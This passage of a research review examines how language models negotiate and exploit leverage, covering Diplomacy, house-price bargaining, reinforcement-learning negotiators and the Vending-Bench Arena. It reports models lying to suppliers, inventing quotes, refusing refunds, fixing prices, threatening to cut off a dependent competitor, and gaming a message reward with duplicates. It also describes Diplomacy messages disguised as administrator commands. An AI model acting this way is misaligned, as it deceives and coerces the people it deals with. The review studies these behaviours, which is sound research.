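The researchers used this tool to study a player in the opposite position. Turkey had four supply centres, and all six other powers considered it an enemy. The researchers told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships in one turn of talks, using a method they chose. They tried each method 20 times with each of three models as Turkey, while Mistral-Small played the other powers.

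Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and messages disguised as commands from an administrator succeeded 31% of the time. A message counted as successful if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, whether or not that power stopped attacking. Still, a player with few alternatives may gain more from deception than from argument, at least against models as easy to deceive as Mistral-Small.

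### How far the prompt changes aggression

General models often play too passively. With the original instructions, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time. Duffy and colleagues tried three increasingly aggressive prompts, which reduced this to 45.8%, then 40.8%, then 24.1%. In the last prompt, they described the model's units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". With that prompt, Devstral-Small, playing as France, captured nearly twice as many centres and won nine games out of ten instead of three.

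The last prompt also gave more examples of how to support an attack, so better technique may explain some of the improvement. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025) reports that aggressive prompts turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender", while Claude Sonnet 4 played well without them.

These results concern moves on the board, and the researchers did not measure whether the prompts also led models to demand more from weak players. But the first of the new prompts told models to support their own attacks first and allies' moves second, which is likely to make them unreliable allies. Promises broken under such a prompt therefore reflect the instructions as much as the model.

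### Tactics in human games and in models' messages

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) studied 4,000 games between people to learn which ways of talking are associated with success. A small language model labelled each message for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, explaining reasons, building rapport, apologizing, sharing personal thoughts, giving compliments and offering reassurance.

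Players who used any of these tactics more tended to gain more supply centres. But they also wrote more, so Li and colleagues adjusted for message length. After the adjustment, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains. Reassurance, reasons, information about others and, more weakly, personal thoughts were associated with losses. Apologies and compliments had no clear association with either.

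A player who is losing ground has more to explain and may reassure a neighbour because the alliance is in trouble, so this doesn't mean that reassuring an ally is a mistake. Discussing moves may also be a result of success, since players with more units have more moves to discuss. Models that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple baseline.

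Li and colleagues then had three language models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write the next message in 1,000 situations from these human games. All three offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. Their friendliness was formulaic, with many lines about continuing to work together and few jokes or admissions of doubt. The model furthest from human style was one its developers had trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. It differed most from people in how it discussed moves and shared information.

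Further training on 18,420 human messages from turns in which players gained centres brought the models closer to human style. The researchers did not have the models play Diplomacy after this training, so it is unknown whether it made them better negotiators. None of the eight tactics is a threat or a demand, so Kimi-K2's ultimatum to Italy would probably count as discussing moves and giving reasons, as would a fair proposal between equals.

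### Training for moves and training for the whole game

A language model can also learn to play Diplomacy well without learning to negotiate. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose orders for one unit at a time in games without messages. Like Diplodocus, it learned to balance a high expected score against staying close to human play. It used 1.5% as much training data as Cicero's move-choosing model and averaged a higher score against a mix of agents, 23.0% compared with 20.8%.

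In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to play Diplomacy with messages. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre gained and lost 1 for each centre lost, with a smaller bonus for holding more centres than it started with. It also earned 0.02 points for each message sent before a move. The reward included no penalty for breaking a promise.

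Over the training run, the model increasingly took on the persona of Napoleon, including royal titles. It also learned to send duplicate messages, which earned points, and began to write duplicate diary entries, which did not. The researchers linked other behaviours to the stage of training, including ultimatums and formal alliance proposals. They did not examine whether the model sent its ultimatums mainly to weak neighbours.

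The researchers tested whether training made the model more likely to propose pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers. They had another language model tell excerpts from early in training apart from later ones, with and without a hint describing this possible change. The hint did not help significantly. This is weak evidence that training left treachery unchanged, because the excerpts were only about 250 tokens long, often too short to contain both a pact and the plan to break it.

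Yan and colleagues also turned ten of the behaviours they had found, including coalition building and returning favours, into instructions for an untrained version of the model. Its average score as France rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They describe ten games with the instructions and ten without, and report a p-value of 0.006. That p-value is consistent with 20 games of each kind, but with ten, the published averages and spreads give about 0.05, so the improvement is less certain than reported. If it is real, models can gain from better cooperation as well as from the harsher prompts that Duffy and colleagues used, though nobody tested coalition building separately from the other instructions.

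Newer models also mislead opponents in other strategy games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and found that they signalled intentions they did not mean to follow. This resembles a false promise in Diplomacy more than a hard bargain with a dependent partner, since a leader can bluff even an equally strong rival.

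## Bargaining experiments that vary each side's alternatives

A Diplomacy player's alternatives depend on the whole board, so it is hard to tell whether a harsh demand is a response to a partner's weakness. Two-party price negotiations allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can change one side's alternative and keep everything else the same. Several experiments with language models come close to this design, but none matches it exactly.

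### What the Nash solution predicts for a house price

Suppose a seller could sell to someone else for $225,000, and the buyer could buy an equally good house for $235,000. These are the worst prices they should each accept. Nash's rule gives the price halfway between them, $230,000, as long as both sides value money in proportion to its amount.

| Situation | Seller could get elsewhere | Buyer would pay elsewhere | Nash price |
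|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $225,000 | $235,000 | $230,000 |
| Seller receives a better offer | $231,000 | $235,000 | $233,000 |
| Seller's other offer falls | $215,000 | $235,000 | $225,000 |
| Buyer finds a cheaper house | $225,000 | $229,000 | $227,000 |
| Buyer's other house becomes dearer | $225,000 | $245,000 | $235,000 |

Each dollar of change in either side's alternative moves the price by 50 cents. If models reacted as weakly as Anbarci and Feltovich's human subjects, the price would move by about 25 cents.

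In the last row, the buyer is more dependent than at the start, but the seller's position is unchanged. A seller that exploits dependence would ask for more. The experimenter needs to record the seller's demands as well as the final price, because a desperate buyer may give in sooner even if the seller demands no more than before. The seller also needs to learn about the buyer's problem, from the prompt or the conversation.

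### Strong and weak sides in "LLM Rationalis?"

The starting prices in this example come from an experiment in *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), in which four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. Each model bargained against a copy of itself 100 times. The seller's private minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's private maximum was $235,000. People who negotiated the same sale in an earlier study typically settled at $230,000, halfway between those limits. The models' median prices were lower, from $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini to $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

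Shah and colleagues varied bargaining power by rewriting the prompts. Their strong seller has had serious interest from another buyer and is in no hurry, while their weak seller wants to sell during a recession "come what may". The strong buyer is an investor with several similar houses to choose from. The weak buyer has young children, a wife who wants to move as soon as possible, and no other leads. The prompts therefore always changed alternatives and time pressure together.

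The table shows median prices in thousands of dollars. The first figure in each cell comes from talks in which the models also had a description of the house and recent prices nearby, and the second from talks without these details.

| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 / 225 | 235 / 232.5 | 225 / 225 | 226.3 / 225 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 / 225 | 235 / 232.5 | 225 / 225 | 235 / 225 |
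| Strong buyer | 230 / 225 | 235 / 231 | 225 / 227.5 | 235 / 225 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 / 225 | 235 / 235 | 225 / 225 | 233.8 / 225 |
| Both weak | 233.8 / 225 | 235 / 231 | 225 / 225 | 225 / 225 |
| Both strong | 230 / 225 | 233.8 / 235 | 225 / 225 | 225 / 225 |

The price should be higher with a strong seller than with a weak one, and lower with a strong buyer than with a weak one. Across the table's 16 such comparisons, the median price moved in the expected direction in two, in the opposite direction in three, and not at all in 11. The largest change was in the opposite direction. With the house details, o4-mini's sellers got $226,300 when strong and $235,000 when weak.

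Shah and colleagues conclude that most of the models ignored leverage. They also found that, when the house details were included, models conceded more from a strong bargaining position than from a weak one. As a buyer, o4-mini conceded fastest when it had other houses to choose from and no reason to hurry.

The reported exception is GPT-4.1-nano. With the house details, it scored 0.71 when strong and 0.54 when weak on an index of rigidity from 0 to 1. Without them, the pattern reversed, to 0.24 when strong and 0.74 when weak. But the index measures how little of the negotiation a player spends conceding quickly, so a player that holds out and then gives way all at once counts as rigid. Without the details, the peak speed of concessions by GPT-4.1-nano's buyers was much higher when they were weak than when they were strong, which suggests that they did respond sensibly. But with the details,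 the model's median price was $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak.

### What the prompts left unchanged

These results are weaker evidence that models ignore alternatives than they first appear, because the prompts described each side's situation differently but kept the same price limits. In all the published prompts, the seller will not go below $225,000 and the buyer cannot go above $235,000. Even the seller who must sell "come what may" is supposed to refuse $224,000. If a model treats the stated limit as its no-deal value, Nash's rule gives $230,000 in all six scenarios, so the model is right to ignore the descriptions.

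Time pressure should still have made some difference. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

The prompts may also explain why so many prices ended at $225,000. This was the seller's minimum, but the prompts for strong and weak buyers also gave it as the buyer's target. Buyers usually opened there, and many sellers revealed their minimum early. A price already at the seller's minimum can't fall further when the seller becomes weaker.

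The published prompts also describe only a player's own position. A seller facing the weak buyer would not know about the children or the lack of other leads unless the buyer mentioned them. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether models use their own strength, and reveals little about whether they would exploit a partner's dependence. Shah and colleagues had no human results for the strong and weak scenarios, so people might have done no better with the same prompts.

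Some models made up alternatives. In the original version of the sale, o4-mini invented one 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people. In the strong and weak scenarios, models did this more often when they lacked the house details.

### Models that understand a partner and give way

A model does not necessarily benefit from information about its partner. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had the language model Qwen3-235B negotiate car sales with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some talks the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

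Each deal's score ran from 0, for the worst contract a player could face, to 1, for that player's ideal. When only the seller had a list, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 22%. These averages appear to cover only completed deals. If failed talks count as 0, the informed seller's average fell further and the buyer's did not rise.

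The models' private reasoning shows that they understood the lists. Halfway through the talks, informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities with more than 70% accuracy. But sellers mostly used their knowledge to accommodate buyers and got little in return, while buyers were more inclined to hold back what the seller wanted. The final price depended only weakly on how much either side cared about price, and much more on the first price proposed.

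Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to list what they would give and ask for before each offer. This did not make deals more efficient, and the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20% when both sides had lists.

The lists covered preferences rather than alternatives, so this experiment does not test whether models exploit dependence. It does suggest that a model could know its partner is desperate and still not ask for more. In a similar result with prices alone, Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the party that knew both sides' limits got the worse deal.

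### GPT-5 against business students

Newer models can negotiate well. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 bargain with students at the end of an MBA negotiation course. In a property price negotiation, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain from the deal, measured from each side's no-deal value. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so its role may explain some of its lead. In a job negotiation with several issues, for which the students had just received extra coaching, the students took 53.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

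When models played each other, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the gain, by about 1.9 percentage points for a difference of one standard deviation. Those with better reputations tended to get a smaller share, by 1.8 points for the same difference. Language models judged both lying and reputation from the transcripts. They may have given hard bargainers a poor reputation for the same conduct that won them a larger share, so the figures don't show that a good reputation itself reduces a model's share.

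Most of the models almost never accepted a deal worse than their own alternative, and even the least reliable, ERNIE-4.5, avoided such deals 95% of the time. The models clearly used their own alternatives to decide when to walk away. But it is unknown whether they would have asked for more from a partner with a worse alternative, because each side knew only its own alternative and Zhu and colleagues did not vary the alternatives within a scenario.

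### Training models to bargain for reward

Training might teach models to use leverage they otherwise ignore. An early attempt to improve their bargaining changed only the prompt. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025) scored buyers on how much they saved, how far they moved the seller's opening price, and how closely their purchase matched what they wanted, then gave the models feedback based on this score. Deal rates rose by 14 to 19 percentage points.

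One of their markets has a single seller, so buyers can't buy from anyone else. The researchers made it by adding this restriction to another of their markets, so the two are fairly comparable. Five models bargained in both markets, with either one product or several on sale, which gives ten comparisons. In nine of them, buyers scored lower when there was only one seller. Many of the differences are within the margins of error, and the scores do not show whether sellers demanded more or buyers gave in sooner. Still, the results lean in the direction bargaining theory predicts, even though the models, which included GPT-3.5, are older than those in "LLM Rationalis?".

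Since then, several teams have used reinforcement learning. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes a 30-billion-parameter model that learned to haggle as a buyer over products from Amazon. Its reward was the share of the available gain that it captured, with 0 for no deal and a penalty for exceeding its budget. It soon learned to open very low, and for a while sellers kept walking away. It then raised its opening offers a little, and later lowered them again without losing deals. By the end it closed 92% of possible deals and captured 84% of the available gain in those deals.

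Prices this close to the seller's limit suggest that sellers with lower limits generally got less. But sellers did better when they sounded desperate. When the researchers prompted some sellers to beg for a higher price, without changing their limits, the trained buyer's share fell to 70%. Begging also helped sellers a little against the untrained models in the same test, including GPT-5.4.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that had alternatives of its own. It dealt with three buyers in separate chats and could send only seven messages in total. It learned to ask for the full list price, see who raised their bid, and concentrate on that buyer. After training, 99.5% of its deals were with the buyer who had the largest budget, up from 57.1%. For GPT-5.1, which usually contacted all three buyers, the figure was 38.2%.

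The trained seller had learned to use its own alternatives, since it could turn down one buyer when another might pay more. This is different from exploiting a buyer's lack of alternatives. No buyer in the experiment could turn to another seller, so the results can't show whether the seller would have asked for less from one who could.

Both trained agents also bluffed. In one transcript, the buyer had a budget of $56 but said at $30, "I can go no higher." In another, the seller told one buyer that it could not go below the list price of $34.99 for an item with a cost of $18.75, then sold it to another buyer for $32.50. The rewards penalized offers beyond an agent's real limit but not false statements about that limit. Single transcripts don't show how often the agents bluffed, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured a fall in honesty after similar training.

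Hard bargaining still lost these agents some deals with unfamiliar partners, though it brought better results than it had for the 2017 agents. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer closed 75% of deals, compared with 91.4% for GPT-5.4 as buyer, but earned more than twice the average reward. In a new market with five buyers, Liu and colleagues' seller closed 70.7% of deals, while Kimi-K2.6 closed 96%, but Liu's seller earned the highest average reward of all the models tested. These tests didn't include people, who might have been less patient.

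Reinforcement learning can also make a model a less demanding negotiator. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled the Qwen3 models' share of the gain but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored the number of deals but reduced the models' share. The researchers blame their reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

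Before any models were trained, five existing ones competed in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations. OpenAI's o3 did best. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, yet it closed 95.6% of possible deals and took 77% of the gain. As a buyer, it sometimes got sellers to accept a loss. When no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 below its own limit 11.5% of the time, although it had the better alternative of refusing.

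In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained language models of four sizes to act as sellers and agree contracts with up to ten terms. The penalty for no deal was worse than the worst possible contract, so any contract was better than none. After the more intensive version of the training, the two largest sellers usually opened by proposing most of the terms themselves, which the untrained ones seldom did. But the sellers' no-deal value never changed, so the training did not reward adjusting to it.

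### Older models, prompts or single negotiations

Shah and colleagues write that bargaining ability does not improve with better models, but all four of their models were small. Tabacof and Joglekar found that training helped larger models more, at least when every size used the same settings. On a scale from -0.3 to 1, training added almost nothing to the score of a seller with 2.3 billion parameters and 0.078 to the score of one with 31 billion. About half of the increase with size coincided with a change in the models' architecture, and faster learning improved the smaller models too.

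However, size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 are large and still failed to profit from the information they had. The buyers in Oh and colleagues' single-seller market were older models, and they may have done somewhat worse because they had no other seller.

The prompts are at least as likely a cause, since Shah and colleagues kept the limits the same in every scenario. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) is a study of supply-chain bargaining designed to separate the effects of model capability, provider and prompt. It includes a related warning that each side's share of the gain reflects behaviour under the study's prompts and may not reveal a model's natural bias.

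A single negotiation also gives a model little chance to learn how much a weak partner would have paid. In longer business simulations, where models deal with the same rivals repeatedly, some did exploit a rival's shortage.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) already provides most of what a better test would need. The researchers had 13 models negotiate prices with a simulated partner whose limit, urgency and rules of behaviour they controlled. In one condition, they also told the models the partner's limit and urgency. Both sides' outside options were worth zero throughout, but the framework allows other values.

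An experimenter could use this approach for the house sale. The model would be the seller, with an alternative worth $225,000, and would be instructed only to get a good price. The simulated buyer's other house would cost $235,000 in half of the talks and $245,000 in the rest, and the prompt would include this price. If the buyer gave the same replies to the same offers in both cases, any difference in the model's demands would come from the information about the buyer's alternative. A model that follows Nash's rule would aim for a price $5,000 higher when the buyer's other house costs $245,000.

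The experimenter could then run the same talks with GPT-4.1-mini and a current frontier model. If only the newer model asked for more, the age or size of the earlier models would most likely explain the null results. If both asked for more when the prompt gave the cost of the other house, but not when it described a growing family with no other leads, the wording would explain them. If both asked for more only after selling to a series of such buyers, the earlier experiments were probably too short.

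## Simulated businesses in which models trade with their rivals

A model that runs a business for a simulated year has more time to learn who depends on it than one that negotiates the price of a single house. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test built by Andon Labs, several language models each run a vending machine at the same location. They compete for customers, but they can also email each other and sell each other stock. Some models used a rival's need for stock to get better terms, and one of them had helped to create that need.

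### How the Arena works

The Arena builds on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a single-player test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its location. It searches the internet for suppliers, bargains with them by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge, trusted ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance.

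In the Arena, each model still has its own score, and customers almost always buy from the cheapest machine. A model that runs short of stock can order from an outside supplier or buy from a rival. How well it would do without a deal with the rival therefore depends on what outside suppliers charge and how many sales it would lose while waiting for a delivery.

The single-player instructions set profit as the primary goal and add, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". In its tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, Andon Labs also instructed the models to "do whatever it takes" to maximize that balance. An Arena prompt printed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview adds the goal of beating rivals: "Your goal is to outperform them and maximize your profits relative to theirs." Under that prompt, the top earners may stay in business after the year ends,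 and the rest "will be shut down".

None of these lines suggests selling to rivals or exploiting their shortages, but a goal of *relative* profit changes which deals are worth making. Suppose a model has a spare chocolate bar that cost it $1, and a rival with an empty machine could sell it for $2.

| Price to the rival | Model's profit | Rival's profit | Change in the model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
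| $1.22 | $0.22 | $0.78 | −$0.56 |
| $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| $1.75 | $0.75 | $0.25 | +$0.50 |

If the model has no other use for the bar, Nash's rule gives a price of $1.50. If the model's only goal is a higher balance, it gains from any price above $1. If its only goal is a bigger lead over this rival, it should refuse to sell for less than $1.50, because a lower price helps the rival more than it helps the model. With several rivals, it may have reason to accept less, since two models that trade on easy terms may both pull ahead of the rest. Still, these instructions reward hard terms more than ordinary business does, because a supplier usually has no reason to want its customers to earn less.

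### A rival with an empty machine

In February 2026, Andon Labs reported on Claude Opus 4.6. One of its rivals in the Arena, Owen, had run out of stock. According to Claude World, a website for Claude users, the model observed that "Owen needs stock badly" and sold Owen goods at markups of 22% to 75%.

This looks like exploiting dependence. The observation about Owen matters more than the markups, because any wholesaler charges more than it paid, even to customers with full shelves. In the chocolate bar example, a 22% markup would leave the rival most of the gain, while a 75% markup would leave it a quarter. Measuring how much Owen's shortage raised the price would require knowing what Opus 4.6 charged a rival that wasn't short of stock.

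The business magazine Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers. Such bad advice can create dependence. A rival that takes $1.80 as the going rate for a bar will readily pay $1.75, even if a cheaper supplier would have charged $1.10. But Opus 4.6 may have given the advice only to raise its rivals' costs, and there is no evidence that it misled Owen before selling to it.

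### The dependent wholesale customer

The clearest case of a model making a rival dependent on it comes from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which Andon Labs had compete with Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic, it turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supply to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that a supplier had not billed it for. The other two models did neither, and Andon Labs judged Mythos Preview substantially more aggressive than both.

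Anthropic gives no prices or dates for this episode, so the numbers here are invented to show how such a threat works. Suppose the competitor buys 100 cans a week from an outside supplier at $1.50 each and sells them at $2.50. Mythos Preview offers the same cans at $1.20, and the competitor accepts and drops its other supplier. Some weeks later, Mythos Preview threatens to stop supplying the competitor unless it raises its price to $3, which would halve its sales. If the competitor had to find a new supplier, its machine would be empty for a week.

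| Competitor's choice | Profit over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Buy from Mythos Preview and set its own price | $520 |
| Buy from Mythos Preview and charge $3 | $360 |
| Refuse, with the old supplier still available | $400 |
| Refuse, after letting the old supplier go | $300 |

Before the wholesale deal, the competitor could have refused the demand and earned $400 instead of $360. Afterwards, refusing leaves it with $300, so it does better by obeying. Its dependence on Mythos Preview, measured against the original wholesale terms, has risen from $120 to $220. The whole increase comes from the week without stock, because the outside supplier's price hasn't changed.

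In terms of the four moves described at the start, the wholesale deal created dependence and the threat to stop deliveries exploited it. The deal may have been honest and even generous. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Mythos Preview feigned interest in goods it didn't want or lied about its own alternatives. It may not have needed to deceive anyone, since such a threat works best when it is true.

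A competitor could have protected itself by keeping a second supplier or a week's reserve of stock. In the example, it would have lost some of the savings from the cheaper cans, but it could then have refused the demand. Real companies that buy from a single supplier face the same choice, but here the supplier also competed for the same customers. If the competitor raised its price, buyers would walk over to the cheaper machine, which could belong to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview could then earn more from its own sales than it lost in wholesale orders.

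In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, calls the case "autonomous collusion". If the aim was to raise prices, customers would have been worse off, as with collusion. But colluding sellers agree because both expect to gain, while this competitor faced a threat and could have ended up worse off than if it had never accepted the wholesale deal, as in the invented example.

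It is unclear how often this happened, whether the competitor obeyed, and whether Mythos Preview planned the threat when it made the first sale or thought of it later. Researchers could use the simulation's records to answer these questions. For every sale between models, they could note the price, how much stock the buyer had left and how soon it could get more elsewhere, then check whether prices and demands rose with the buyer's need.

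### Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) lists lying about refunds and using their leverage as suppliers to dictate a competitor's prices among the practices of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as a group. Andon Labs found neither practice in Opus 4.8, which still fixed prices but did so less often than the earlier models.

Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business. It paid suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did for the same goods, lost thousands of dollars to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty. It could hardly have become a rival's wholesaler, because it had little stock to spare and no price advantage. Poor trading could therefore explain why Opus 4.8 didn't use supply as leverage over rivals, but not why it stopped lying about refunds. Lying about refunds takes no skill, so some of the improvement was probably a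 real change in conduct.

Opus 4.8 also still made threats, frequently warning other models of a price war if they undercut an agreed price. In one email, it told a rival called Eastport that it and another seller had "far deeper reserves" and that Eastport "would bleed out first". If the claim was true, Opus 4.8 was exploiting Eastport's dependence on the agreement as openly as if it had threatened to cut off supply. Andon Labs classified the email as price-fixing, which makes Opus 4.8 look gentler towards its rivals than it was.

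In June, Claude Fable 5 also planned to create a captive customer. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the model's plan to sell stock to a competitor and so control the competitor's prices. Its reasoning mentions "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The published account of Mythos Preview includes no such explicit intention to create dependence. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer.

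Despite these tactics, Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. It also earned less than Opus 4.7 when it played alone, so its poor result against rivals doesn't show that seeking control over a competitor is a bad strategy. It does show that a model can seek such control without being good enough at business to profit from it, which weakens the idea that Opus 4.8 refrained from seeking it only because it traded badly.

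### GPT-5.5 earned more with less misconduct

A model could win without treating others badly. GPT-5.5 made more money in the Arena than Opus 4.7, even though Opus 4.7 bargained dishonestly. Opus 4.7 invented quotes when negotiating with suppliers, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods, of which GPT-5.5 paid all and Opus 4.7 paid none.

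Sources quotes Petersson's view that GPT-5.5 was "basically clean" and won by offering lower prices. That fits a market in which most customers go to the cheapest machine. A seller who can undercut everyone needs no power over its rivals, because it will attract customers even if a rival refuses to deal with it. GPT-5.5's one lapse in those games was taking part in price cartels. In the later games against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, it never accepted an invitation to collude.

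### Opus 5 as wholesaler

In July, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 sold wholesale to its rivals and linked their discounts to its own retail pricing. It also broke 11 truces, while the other two models broke 2 and 1.

A conditional discount is usually milder than a threat to stop deliveries, because a rival who refuses the condition can still buy the goods at the ordinary wholesale price. But if the wholesaler sets that price very high and the rival can't buy elsewhere, offering a discount for charging what the wholesaler asks is equivalent to penalizing the rival for refusing. Judging whether Opus 5 was exploiting its rivals' dependence therefore requires knowing what they would have paid other suppliers.

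Breaking a truce breaks a commitment, and a rival that relied on it could lose a lot of sales. But a model that negotiates many truces has more of them to break. Kimi-K2's record in Diplomacy was informative because Duffy and colleagues divided its broken promises by all the promises they had identified. The count of 11 broken truces must likewise be divided by the total number of truces made before anyone can call Opus 5 less trustworthy per promise than GPT-5.6 Sol.

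Opus 5's best-known score, an average of $11,182, did not come from these tactics either. Andon Labs' own leaderboard lists it as the average from the single-player test, where Opus 5 had no rivals to supply or betray. Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* both connect it with the competition between models instead.

### Why price-fixing is a different matter

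Much of the publicity about the Arena concerns cartels. When two models agree to charge more, both expect to gain at their customers' expense. A customer who dislikes one machine's price can no longer get a better one from the machine next to it. The agreement makes customers more dependent on the sellers, but it doesn't make either seller dependent on the other. A model's readiness to fix prices is therefore poor evidence that it would exploit a weak trading partner.

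Manton Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which all the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of its 65-cent profit on each bottle and could win nearly every customer until the others reacted. Breaking the agreement hurt the other models but let customers pay slightly less than the cartel price.

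Price-fixing also varied from one model to the next, but not in line with the use of supply leverage. Opus 4.8 showed no use of supply leverage but agreed to a scheme that raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%. Fable 5 was the only model to propose collusion in its five Arena games. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, while its successor did so in none.

### Models released since August 2026

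Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the newest Arena results. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games among the three models in the title.

| Model | Average balance in the Arena | Average balance playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | $10,537 |

None of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. The post's opening overview also includes no case of a model making a rival dependent on its supplies. All three models deceived suppliers, mostly by lying about their own alternatives.

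Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda when it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested but failed to get. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price, which cut the model's cost per soda by about a quarter. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's price list. Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to lower a price from $2.55 to $2.45, then told another supplier that it already had the lower price.

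In lies like these, the model pretends to need the supplier less than it does, which is nearly the reverse of exploiting the supplier's dependence. It would have reason to lie even to a supplier with plenty of other customers.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model when it wrote the message, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. By this standard, GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers, while the more profitable GPT-6 Astra never lied. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that suppliers had not charged it for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to rivals as well as suppliers and refused most refunds.

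### Did the instructions ask for it?

Anyone who tells a model to beat its rivals or be shut down should expect it to compete aggressively. A defender of the models could also compare the Arena to poker or Diplomacy, where an honest person can bluff because all the players accept bluffing. On this view, the Arena measures skill at a competitive game and is weak evidence of how a model would treat a real supplier.

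However, the quoted instructions don't say that deception is allowed, and the emails are supposed to come from businesses. People who run a shop for profit don't usually assume they may invent quotes or refuse every refund. A model that isn't sure whether it may do these things could ask, or assume that it may not.

The comparison between models is more persuasive. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 competed in the same games, yet one paid every refund and the other paid none. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 played under the same threat of shutdown as Mythos Preview but, unlike Mythos Preview, did not try to control a competitor through its supplies. The instructions can explain why all the models pursued profit, but not why they pursued it so differently. Opportunity could still explain part of the difference, since only a model with cheap stock to spare can become a wholesaler.

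The relative goal makes the results hard to generalize. A wholesaler told only to earn as much as possible might prefer a healthy customer that buys more every month. Running the same games with that goal, and without the threat of shutdown, would show how much of the pressure on rivals comes from the contest itself. The agent would still learn of a rival's weakness in the same way, but it would have less reason to keep the rival weak.

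Andon Labs explains the difference between models by saying that models want to misbehave if their training environment rewards it, but don't want to think of themselves as bad, so they find excuses. Fable 5's reasoning fits the claim about excuses. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered it again as "market stabilization". The claim about training is harder to assess from the Arena, because the training took place before the test and Andon Labs did not control it.

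### Few games and selected quotations

Most Arena results come from four to six games. If three equally good models play four games, one of them will win at least three about a third of the time, so GPT-6 Sol's victories alone don't prove much. Its large lead in the single-player test makes them more convincing.

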